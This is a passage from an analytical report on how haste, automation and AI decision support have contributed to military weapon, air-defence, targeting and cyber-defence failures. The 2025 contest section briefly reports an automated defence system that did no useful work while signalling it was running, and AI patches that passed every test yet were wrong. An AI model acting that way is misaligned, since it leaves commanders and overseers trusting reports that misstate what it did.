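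Haste makes good testing less likely, because trials take time and are among the first things that people in a hurry cut. Tuve and the Polaris managers could both test and hurry because they had generous budgets and the highest priority.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The most obvious difference is that software is easier to correct. The Defense Department had to modify about 135,000 rifles in Vietnam alone, and the redesigned buffer went into production five months after final approval. A supplier could send corrected software to every unit in hours.

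But manufacturing was only a small part of the delay in these cases. Most of the 21-month delay with the Mark 14 was spent persuading the bureau that there was a problem and then finding the cause. Colt noticed the M16's faster cycling a year before the wave of reports from Vietnam. Problems with AI may be harder to recognise, because a faulty summary is easier to miss than a jammed rifle.

Software updates can also spread faults as quickly as repairs. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers. Suppose each of 30 rifles has an independent 1% chance of jamming in a fight. More than two would jam in only about one fight in 300. Now suppose 30 drones run the same program, which has a 1% chance of a fault that disables them all in a fight. The average loss is the same, but all 30 would fail together in one fight in 100. Commanders can reduce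 this danger by updating a few units first and waiting to see whether they fail before updating the rest. Tuve's inspectors did something similar when they sampled each batch of fuzes.

The change in the M16's powder is the closest parallel to an AI model that changes after testing. The rifle that soldiers carried looked the same as the one the Army had evaluated, but it behaved differently. The Army tested the change but did not measure the effect that mattered. The review panel also complained that engineers had altered the rifle by trial and error, with little understanding of how the powder affected its reliability. Developers often adjust language models in much the same way, so tests of a new version need to cover what the old one did well, not only what the developers meant to improve.

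Army officers who thought the M16 would soon be replaced had little reason to study it carefully, but the wait for a better rifle was long. A force that expects a new AI model every few months could, for the same reason, keep neglecting whichever one it is using.

The comparison also depends on what the AI is for. Software that guides a drone to a target resembles the proximity fuze, because operators can test it thousands of times and usually see whether it worked. Battlefield mistakes can also be obvious, as when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft. AI for nuclear warning is more like the W47, because real attacks almost never test it.

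The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can waive testing rules to save time. Before waiving a rule, the board could check whether trained staff can follow it without losing any time, as Lion's gun crews did with theirs.

### What a fair sample would need

These cases are famous mostly because they went badly, which makes them a poor guide to how dangerous haste is. Measuring the danger also requires knowing how many hurried and unhurried programmes there were in total. Suppose historians know of 30 weapons that failed disastrously, 20 of them hurried. If there were 300 hurried programmes and 100 unhurried ones, the failure rates would be about 7% and 10%, so the hurried programmes would have done slightly better. If there were 100 of each, the rates would be 20% and 10%.

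A fair study would start from a complete list, such as every weapon the United States brought into service between 1940 and 1970, and record how rushed each one was before looking at how it turned out. Rush could be measured by the share of planned trials a force had finished when it began to rely on the weapon. To reliably detect a difference between failure rates of 20% and 10%, researchers would need about 200 rushed programmes and 200 unrushed ones. The same problem applies to the early faults in missile-warning systems, where there are far fewer cases.

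Researchers would also have to account for war, because forces both hurry most and use their weapons most in wartime, which makes the faults of hurried weapons more likely to be found. The Mark 14 torpedo would have kept its good reputation if peace had lasted. Failures per use would be a fairer measure than failures per programme, although it would not work for nuclear warheads.

How successful a weapon appears also depends on when it is assessed. A study that ended in 1962 would have counted Polaris as a complete success, while one that ended in 1966 would have found a large share of its warheads useless. Secrecy also distorts the record. Soviet officials hid the R-16 explosion for decades and said little about a rocket that exploded during fuelling at the Plesetsk launch site in 1980, killing 48 people. That type of rocket had been flying for 16 years with a single failure in flight, and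 preparations had gone normally. Accidents like this also belong in the comparison, but people looking for examples of haste have no reason to collect them.

Someone would have to start keeping records of military AI now. Engineers can still take apart the rifles and torpedoes that survive in museums, but once a force has replaced an AI model, nobody can re-examine the model's mistakes unless the force has kept that exact version, its test results and its error reports.

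## Accidents with automated air defence and AI decision support

After the crew of the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988, investigators used recordings from the ship's Aegis air-defence system to compare what its sensors had detected with what the crew had believed. No accident involving newer AI has produced public evidence as good as this. But air-defence crews have had to judge a machine's output within minutes or seconds for decades, so their accidents are a reasonable guide to what can go wrong when commanders rely on AI.

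| Accident | Deaths | What the system showed | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, July 1988 | 290 | A climbing aircraft | A diving fighter |
| Patriot at Dhahran, February 1991 | 28 | Nothing to fire at | Nothing to fire at |
| Patriot and a British Tornado, March 2003 | 2 | An anti-radar missile | An anti-radar missile |
| Patriot and a US Navy F/A-18, April 2003 | 1 | A ballistic missile | A ballistic missile |
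| USS Gettysburg, December 2024 | 0 | An aircraft without reliable identification | A cruise missile |

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The ship's crew shot the airliner down seven minutes later. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, calculated that the ship's captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

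An operator had reported an identification code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The Navy's investigators concluded that the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had left the equipment aimed at the airport while the airliner flew on. Another sailor looked for the flight in a timetable and missed it. The crew radioed warnings, but mostly on a military frequency that airliners do not monitor. Near the end, crew members called out that the aircraft was descending towards them, although the tapes show that it was climbing the whole time.

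Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, found that Aegis had worked as designed. He thought that stress and the "unconscious distortion of data" by people who expected an attack had probably played a major part. But he also recommended showing altitude on the ship's large screens. Operators had been reading it from small displays and working out for themselves whether it was rising or falling. His verdict on the equipment therefore looks generous, because correct altitude data were of little use if the crew could easily misread them in the three minutes they had to decide.

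The frigate Sides tracked the same aircraft with older equipment. Its captain saw that the aircraft was climbing and decided it was no threat. This shows that a calmer crew had enough time to judge the aircraft correctly. It is not a fair comparison of the two ships' equipment, because the captain of the Sides was not in a gunfight at the time.

### Patriot in two wars

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery covered the area but never fired. The following year, GAO reported that a software error, which grew the longer the system ran, had made the battery look for the missile in the wrong place.

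The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second from the moment it was switched on. A tenth has no exact form in binary, just as a third has none in decimal, so the computer rounded it down and lost about 0.000000095 seconds with each tick. The battery had been running for 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks:

clock error = 3,600,000 × 0.000000095 seconds ≈ 0.34 seconds

After first detecting a missile, the computer used its clock time to predict where the radar should search next. GAO calculated that the radar searched 687 metres from the right place. It found nothing there, so the system gave the operators no target. The designers had expected crews to move the battery often and run it for only a few hours at a time. After eight hours, the error would have been 55 metres.

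Israeli users had reported the problem two weeks earlier. The Army warned its units about "very long run times" but did not say how long that was. Restarting the computer would have cleared the error in about a minute. Corrected software arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Faster delivery might well have saved the 28 soldiers, so this accident supports the case for speed in Hegseth's strategy. It also supports the case for longer trials, since a 100-hour test could have exposed the fault before the war.

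In March 2003 a Patriot battery near the Iraq-Kuwait border classified a returning British Tornado jet as a radar-homing missile. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen. A British inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad for the threat from Iraq, and that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The battery also lacked communications that might have given it a better picture of air traffic. According to the inquiry, Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

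The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the aircraft's changing path would probably have changed its classification. This is a good argument for giving crews more time to decide, but a crew that waits while a real anti-radar missile approaches may die, and this crew could not have known whether they were facing a missile or an aircraft.

On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had identified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, and some 60 Patriot batteries had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Patriots shot down only about one friendly sortie in 20,000, but two of the 11 objects they engaged were friendly aircraft. Because real targets were rare, even a low error rate made mistakes a large share of engagements,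 just as rare attacks make false alarms a large share of missile warnings. The board criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation, which suited a heavy missile attack much better than a sky full of friendly aircraft.

### USS Gettysburg

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. The carrier's aircraft were landing after hours of strikes and defence against drones and missiles. The cruiser then misidentified friendly F/A-18 fighters, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation.

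At 11:25 p.m. Gettysburg's crew fired a missile at a Super Hornet they had mistaken for a cruise missile. The two aviators saw the missile turn towards them and ejected before it destroyed their jet. About a minute later the cruiser's crew fired at a second Super Hornet. Its pilot had a hand on the ejection handle when the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. The crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

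Several ways of recognising a friendly aircraft had failed or weakened at the same time. By one account, the ship's identification equipment broke down 11 times a day on average. Link 16, the network the strike group uses to share aircraft positions, kept dropping out. The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead was also having trouble with its radar. This combination of failures resembles the accidents that Perrow described.

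The crew did not clearly understand which identification functions were working. That may have been worse than the breakdowns, because a crew that knows its equipment is unreliable can demand other proof before firing. Investigators also found that Gettysburg had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days and took no part in planning the strikes. They blamed poor joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for crew members speaking up to stop a mistake. They held the captain responsible for the decision to fire, which they judged wrong given all the information available.

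The strike group's legal officer noticed friendly markings on one supposed missile. Then somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* quotes the finding that the officer in charge of the watch took almost five minutes to order a halt. An immediate order might have stopped the second missile. The Navy relieved the captain in January 2025 and has declined to say what else it did to hold people accountable.

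Since the accident, the Navy has spent over $55 million on correcting Aegis and has started 15 training initiatives. One official said that the identification problem appeared "across the board", not just on this cruiser. Still, better software would not have solved every problem on the deployment, which led to four Navy accident investigations. The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* covers another of the accidents, in which the carrier hit a merchant ship near Port Said. Investigators found that this collision was also avoidable. Sailors described "a pressurized schedule" and a culture of "just get it done", which could contribute to either kind of accident.

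### From sensor data to a target list

Aegis and Patriot mostly followed rules that engineers had written. Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, relies much more on programs trained on data. Satellites, drones and other sensors supply images and signals, and image-recognition software marks whatever looks like a missile launcher or a command post. Maven plots these detections on a map alongside other intelligence and existing target files. Staff turn a detection into a candidate target, and the software helps them rank the candidates and match each one with an aircraft or weapon. A commander then approves or rejects the strike.

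Errors can enter at any of these steps. Early in 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven and under 30% when it was snowing. Image recognition has improved since, so Maven's figures are probably too pessimistic now. But even perfect recognition would only establish that a building stands at certain coordinates. The claim that the navy uses the building comes from a database entry that may be years old.

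The US military used Maven heavily in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Maven included Anthropic's language model Claude and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Military Times, citing the Washington Post, reports instead that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates, which helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. If the second account is right, many of the targets did not come from the AI.

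The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reports that Trump launched the attack within hours of declaring that the government would stop using Anthropic's tools. The armed forces evidently could not or would not remove the software that quickly.

The pace of the first day limits how carefully people could have checked 1,000 targets. None of the staff numbers below are official.

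| Assumption | Time per target |
|---|---|
| One commander approves every target in 24 hours, without a break | 86 seconds |
| 20 analysts work in two 12-hour shifts | 14 minutes |
| 100 analysts work in two 12-hour shifts | 72 minutes |
| 20 analysts review the list over 60 eight-hour days before the war | 9.6 hours |

If two analysts had to check each target independently, the times in the last three rows would halve. Adding analysts gives each of them more time per target, but it gives no extra time to a commander who has to approve every strike personally. Several commanders can share the approvals, but each then sees less of the campaign.

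American planners had studied Iran for years, so the last row may be more accurate for fixed targets such as bases. The shorter times are more likely for targets that appeared after the war began. The 86-second figure is therefore not evidence that anyone approved a strike in that time.

Some officers want decisions at roughly that speed. In 2024 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported that about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven in exercises, had matched the output of a targeting staff of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps was aiming for 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which with 20 people would leave 72 seconds of one person's time per decision. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate its results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI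 military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### Lavender

The anonymous account of Israeli officers spending 20 seconds on each target comes from an April 2024 report by the magazines +972 and Local Call, which interviewed six intelligence officers. The officers said that a system called Lavender scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that at its peak it had marked about 37,000 as suspected militants. The army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found the system right about 90% of the time. One officer said he mainly used his 20 seconds to confirm that the target was a man.

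One person spending 20 seconds on each name could go through all 37,000 in 206 hours, or about five working weeks. If the error rate was 10%, some 3,700 of those people were not militants. Checking the target's sex would have caught very few of these mistakes. These figures don't show how many of the 3,700 the army attacked, because a person could be marked without being attacked.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether somebody is one. It called its information systems "merely tools for analysts" and said the list in question was a database for cross-checking intelligence. It also said its rules required analysts to verify independently that each target was lawful.

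The officers and the army agree that software organised information about possible targets and that a person made the decision, but they disagree about whether that person did any real checking. The officers could describe only what they saw. The army's statement describes its rules, which people under pressure may not have followed. The army has not published review times and rejection rates, which could settle the disagreement.

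### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, an American missile hit a primary school in Minab, southern Iran. The Decoder summarises a Los Angeles Times report on the investigators' findings.

The United States had classified the building as part of an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. That tool had no link to the official database the armed forces use to develop targets, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected its entry. According to the New York Times, the images they used were seven years old.

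The official database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. An automated replacement is years behind schedule, and GAO pointed out long-standing problems in 2020. The armed forces have therefore adopted AI for selecting targets much faster than they have modernised the data it relies on.

Target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target, might have caught the error, but it is optional. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anybody vetted this one. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Shanahan, the first head of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.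 He added that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

Reports of the death toll differ. The Decoder estimates that 120 children died. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) puts the total at more than 150. Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School* gives 175 to 180, most of them girls aged seven to 12. The Decoder's figure counts only children, so the reports conflict less than they seem to.

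The claim that AI caused the strike remains unproven. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and that humans approved the strike. His statement doesn't show whether AI suggested this building. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame people rather than AI. People certainly failed to update the database, but officials who favour military AI would have a reason to stress that. Members of Congress asked whether a human had verified the target, but had not received an answer when Military Times reported their question.

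People could have made the same mistake without AI. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Planners had the wrong location for their intended target, and the databases that should have revealed the error still listed the embassy at its former address.

AI may still have contributed indirectly by increasing the number of targets. Suppose one target record in 100 is dangerously out of date and reviewers catch nine in ten of these errors. A force that strikes 100 targets makes 0.1 serious mistakes on average, while one that strikes 1,000 with equally good data and reviewers makes one. If the larger campaign also gives reviewers less time, and they catch only five in ten, the expected number rises to five.

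Some targeting experts draw the opposite lesson from Minab and want more AI. Software could compare every target with public maps and refer anything suspicious to an analyst. This check would have taken seconds and would probably have caught the school, because it had been open for years. The missing link to the 2019 note is a simpler problem that ordinary software could have solved years earlier.

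### The report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report had been prepared using a chatbot and was false, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), the CNN article that broke the story in September. The article relies on four unnamed sources, and neither the intelligence report nor the chatbot's answer is public.

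The error began when an analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. A former senior official said the two are not necessarily very different.

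The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar format apparently made a flawed analysis look like any other intelligence product. Readers might also think that public and secret sources had each pointed to the same cargo, when one chatbot had interpreted both. Attaching the relevant lines of the manifest would have let readers check the claim.

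Commanders then prepared to intercept the ship. All four of CNN's sources described these plans, according to the CNN wording reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship. One of those two and a third source said that military aircraft were already in the air. Ynet's retelling attributes all of these details to all four sources, which overstates the evidence.

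Retellings also differ on who discovered the mistake. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst, but it seems to have misread CNN's sentence, which said that "officials dug deeper" into the analyst's report just before the operation and found that AI had helped to produce it. In CNN's account, people further along the chain caught the error after the analyst who had used the chatbot missed it.

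Nobody has said publicly why those officials took a closer look. Commanders may always re-examine the intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, in which case an existing safeguard worked, though late. It is also possible that one officer happened to find the claim odd and the United States was lucky. How often such an error would get through depends heavily on which explanation is correct.

Schuler and Ynet report that the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, while Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) says they declined to comment. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP story, adds that Central Command did not immediately reply. None of these reports contains an official confirmation or denial. CNN also could not determine what the ship was actually carrying,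 so outsiders cannot judge how reasonable the chatbot's mistake was.

One source said that the report "almost started a war". Boarding the ship would have been a serious provocation and could have led to inadvertent escalation if the crew had resisted or a Chinese warship had been nearby. War would still have required further decisions in both capitals. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed it for weeks, until an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. China was furious but did not retaliate with force. The United States made that mistake without a chatbot. The inspection was also much safer than an armed boarding at sea, because it took place in port and with China's consent.

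This decision could have been made more slowly than those on the Vincennes or the Gettysburg, because a cargo ship takes hours or days to reach port, which is usually long enough to ask an expert what a manifest means. The chatbot probably saved the analyst some time, but nobody seems to have used that time to check the answer before forces began to prepare. Amoroso and colleagues call this kind of time pressure induced, because it comes from how people organise the work.

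### The missing error rate

CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, but they did not say how many, or out of how many reports. Four such errors in a year would be a rate of one in 2,500 if analysts wrote 10,000 reports with the help of AI, but one in 250,000 if they wrote a million. Analysts without AI also make mistakes, and nobody has published an error rate for them that would allow a comparison. Schuler adds that different parts of the armed forces use different AI systems and have no single standard for verifying the output, so even their own error counts might not be comparable.

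As with hurried weapons, the incidents that become public are not a representative sample. The Minab strike killed children in a country whose government wanted the world to know, while a mistaken strike on an empty warehouse may never be investigated. The report about the ship became known because several people talked to CNN months later. AI errors may also be easier to publicise at the moment, because they make better headlines than mistakes by human analysts.

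The mistakes that AI prevents are even harder to count. If Maven had found the analyst's note from 2019, staff would have removed the school from the list, and probably nobody outside the command would have heard about it. Air defence is a partial exception, because an incoming missile is a visible event. The Defense Science Board could compare nine engagements of incoming missiles with two shootdowns of friendly aircraft. No public source gives comparable counts of the wrong targets that Maven proposed and the wrong targets that it helped to remove.

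Auditors could estimate the error rate by investigating a random sample of targets, including those that nobody has complained about. To reliably detect an increase from one serious error in 1,000 targets to two, they would need about 23,500 targets chosen with AI and the same number chosen without it. American forces hit just over 3,000 targets in the first days of the Iran war, according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Decoder cites. Even a thorough audit of those days could miss a doubling of the error rate.

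Measuring how often reviewers miss errors would be easier. Airport security services insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to learn how many the screeners miss. During exercises, a command could similarly insert false targets, such as a school labelled as a barracks. If reviewers missed 20 out of 200, their estimated miss rate would be 10%, give or take about four percentage points. The command could then shorten the review from an hour to ten minutes, and then to one minute, and record how many more false targets the reviewers missed.

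## Automated cyber defence and its failures

Software that defends computer networks often has to act before anyone can review its decision. It stops many attacks, but it has also disabled machines it was supposed to protect, as in July 2024, when a faulty update to such software crashed about 8.5 million computers. No public evidence links automated cyber defence to an armed clash, so the fear that it could start one rests mostly on inference.

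### The defensive cycle

Suppose an officer at an air base opens an email attachment that contains malware. In the detection step, a monitoring program on the computer records that the word processor has started a second program, which is contacting a server abroad. Software or an analyst then judges whether the activity is hostile. If it is, the next step is isolation, which means cutting the computer off from the network and disabling the officer's account. Patching changes the word processor's code so that the same attack no longer works. Restoring means rebuilding the computer from a clean copy and reconnecting it.

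Armed forces do not publish full lists of what their software may do alone. Public descriptions of American programmes suggest roughly this division:

| Step | Does software act alone? | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Yes | Missing an intruder |
| Judging | Yes for known malware, often not for odd behaviour | Mistaking normal work for an attack |
| Isolating | Often for office computers, rarely for weapons or command systems | Cutting off a machine that somebody needs |
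| Patching | Often for office software, after trials for critical systems | Breaking the software |
| Restoring | Partly | Restoring a copy that is also infected |
| Acting outside one's own network | No, as far as anyone has disclosed | Hitting a bystander |

The Pentagon's Comply-to-Connect programme, for example, checks devices as they join a network and can quarantine those that lack required patches.

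Judging whether activity is hostile is the hardest step to automate because attacks are rare compared with normal activity, which is also why most missile alarms are false. Suppose software checks each of 100,000 computers once an hour and wrongly flags one as compromised once in every 100,000 judgements. It would produce 24 false alarms a day, or 168 for each real intrusion if there were one intrusion a week. If the software only alerts an analyst, these errors waste time, but if it isolates every machine it flags, 24 people a day lose the use of their computers.

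*Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (Iannacone and Bridges, 2019), a survey of how researchers evaluate cyber defence tools, quotes an early finding that hundreds of false alarms a day make a detection system almost unusable. It also finds little agreement on what "normal traffic" is, so a system may do much worse on a network unlike the one in its trials. When a war starts, military staff work at night, move to new bases and send far more data, so the software may raise the most false alarms when losing a computer would do the most harm.

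### Why attack speed favours automation

In January 2003, the number of computers infected by a self-spreading program called Slammer initially doubled every 8.5 seconds, fast enough to turn one infected machine into about 130 in a minute. Slammer reached most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes, before most administrators knew it existed.

Human intruders are slower, but not always by much. The security company CrowdStrike reported that in 2024 criminal intruders took 48 minutes on average to move from the first computer they broke into to another, and that the fastest took 51 seconds. An analyst who needs ten minutes to examine an alert would finish before the average intruder moved on, but not before the fastest did. CrowdStrike sells automated defence, so it has an interest in these figures.

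AI gives more attackers that kind of speed. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed the rise to cheap, capable AI models combined with attack software originally meant for testing defences. The attackers had become faster and more persistent, but none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. A week later, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in the most advanced models changes the risk for every organisation.

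The NCSC's finding supports automation, but also routine preventive work. Slammer used a flaw that Microsoft had fixed six months earlier, so computers with that patch were protected from it without a split-second response.

### A contest that rewarded doing nothing

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, held two contests for machines that find and repair software flaws without human help. The first, the Cyber Grand Challenge, held its final in August 2016. Seven machines defended copies of the same programs while attacking one another's copies. *DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge Ends With Mayhem* (Kerner, 2016) reports that the machines produced 421 replacement programs over 96 rounds and that the whole effort cost about $55 million.

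In each round, a machine's score for one program was:

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

Availability measured whether the program still worked, on a scale from 0 to 1. Security was 2 if nobody broke into the program and 1 if somebody did. Evaluation ran from 1 to 2 and rose with successful attacks on rivals. A machine that did nothing would therefore score 200 for an unbreached program and 100 for a breached one.

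The security blogger fuzyll (2016), in *the only winning move*, used DARPA's data to calculate how such an idle machine would have done:

| Machine | Total score |
|---|---|
| Mayhem (winner) | 270,042 |
| Xandra (second) | 262,036 |
| Doing nothing | 258,500 |
| Mechanical Phish (third) | 254,452 |

The winner scored only 4.5% more than a machine that did nothing would have, and a fault had left the winner idle for roughly the last 30 rounds. This comparison may overstate the score for doing nothing, because some attacks that failed against patched programs might have worked against unpatched ones. Doing nothing was a good strategy partly because the attackers were weak, exploiting only 20 of the 87 vulnerable programs, according to *Rise of the HaCRS* (2017). Patching also lost points, since a program was unavailable during its replacement and a bad patch could break it.

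The team behind Mechanical Phish described its compromises in the hacker magazine Phrack (2017). The system could patch each program in three ways, and the fastest version was also the most likely to be broken. During the final, it checked only that a patched program did not crash on a few trivial inputs, such as a single letter or some blank lines, because almost no patches had failed the team's more thorough tests beforehand. In the qualifying round, at least one other team patched programs to shut down wherever they would have crashed. This scored points, but on a military network it would give an attacker an easy way to shut the program down.

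### What the 2025 machines fixed and broke

The seven teams' systems in the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, held in August 2025, could use large language models. They worked for about 143 hours on real open-source software in which the organisers had planted flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and the average task cost about $152. The systems also found real, unplanted flaws. DARPA counted 18 of these at the time, but *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the contest's data, reports 25, of which the systems patched 12.

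Those totals count a flaw as patched if any team fixed it, so they leave out the failed attempts. Zhang and colleagues give each team's number of patches and its accuracy, from which the number of correct patches follows:

| Team, in order of final rank | Patches | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 37 | 31 | 84% |
| Trail of Bits | 24 | 19 | 79% |
| Theori | 63 | 20 | 32% |
| Fuzzing Brain | 60 | 14 | 23% |
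| Shellphish | 11 | 11 | 100% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| All teams | 202 | 99 | 49% |

About half of the patches were wrong. Most of the wrong ones came from Theori and Fuzzing Brain, which submitted bursts of them for a few programs. The other five teams were right 82% of the time. The scoring encouraged haste, because a patch lost up to half its value if it came late, while a team that was wrong half the time lost only 6% of its points. A commander would probably want errors penalised more heavily than delays.

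Automated tests often fail to catch a bad patch. *PatchIsland* (2026) distinguishes a plausible patch, which blocks the known attack and passes the tests, from a correct one, and explains that the organisers checked patches by hand for this reason. Zhang and colleagues also gave the flaws to Claude Code, a general programming agent. Of its 53 patches that passed every automated test, 20 were wrong. Errors in patches from that agent and a simpler one included loops cut short without fixing the underlying fault, a missing security setting, new memory leaks, and an image program that produced the wrong colours. An operator might notice the wrong colours but would have no reason to suspect the missing setting.

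The systems also failed. Lacrosse's system stopped permanently when its main scheduling computer ran out of memory. Team Atlanta's winning system did no useful work on one group of programs but kept sending signals that it was running. A commander receiving such signals would believe that software was defending the network when it was not.

AI models have improved a great deal since 2025, so a similar contest today would probably produce fewer wrong patches. It would still need to measure availability, because the 2025 contest judged patches to source code, whereas the 2016 contest penalised a machine for interrupting a running service. A perfect patch that takes 45 minutes is also too late to stop an intruder who moves to another machine in 51 seconds, so software would still have to isolate machines first.

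These systems have been slow to enter use. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that all seven were largely unusable outside their original teams, because each depended on cloud infrastructure that no longer existed. They adapted the winner to run elsewhere and used it to find ten previously unknown flaws.

The Pentagon had more success with Mayhem. In 2020 it gave Mayhem's developer a contract worth up to $45 million to look for flaws in military software, which testers can do before anyone depends on the software. DARPA's CASTLE programme trains AI agents in simulated networks to resist intruders. A NATO research group has designed an agent to defend vehicles without human approval when they lose contact with headquarters. There are no public figures on how often such agents disconnect the wrong system in real operations.

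### The CrowdStrike update

The largest known failure of automated defence involved CrowdStrike's Falcon, a program that monitors companies' and governments' computers for intruders. The failure involved neither an attacker nor a misjudged alarm. Falcon runs in the kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, where a program can monitor almost everything but an error can crash the whole machine.

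At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent Windows computers running its Falcon security software a small file for detecting a new attack technique. The file required 21 pieces of information, but the installed program supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the twenty-first, it accessed memory outside the permitted range, and Windows crashed. Many machines crashed again at every restart because Falcon loaded early in the start-up process.

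CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, according to Microsoft, it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, an average of roughly 1,800 a second. That was under 1% of all Windows computers, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion. Withdrawing the file did not help computers that could no longer start, so technicians had to repair many machines by hand.

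CrowdStrike had tested this feature, but its tests accepted any value in the twenty-first field, so they never exposed the mismatch. A program that checked such files before release also contained an error and passed this one. Falcon did not check how many inputs it received. CrowdStrike released new versions of the program in stages, but it sent files like this one to all customers at once because they wanted quick protection against new attacks. Installing the file on a few ordinary computers first would almost certainly have revealed the fault.

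McAfee, another security company, had made a different mistake in April 2010. Its antivirus program misidentified an essential part of Windows XP as a virus and automatically removed it from computers around the world, including many in hospitals and police departments.

### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026 several large organisations suffered outages within a week. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report, give these explanations:

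| Date | Organisation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | A hidden defect in a network fix that it began installing in the summer |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | A network malfunction |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | "Scheduled routine maintenance", or urgent patching |

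The aviation failure stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours. The NSA outage is the most relevant to military networks because it took down an internal network that the agency uses for classified information.

The NSA attributed its outage to routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" after staff patched newly found flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. AI had helped to find those flaws. Both accounts could be true if staff installed the urgent patches during scheduled maintenance.

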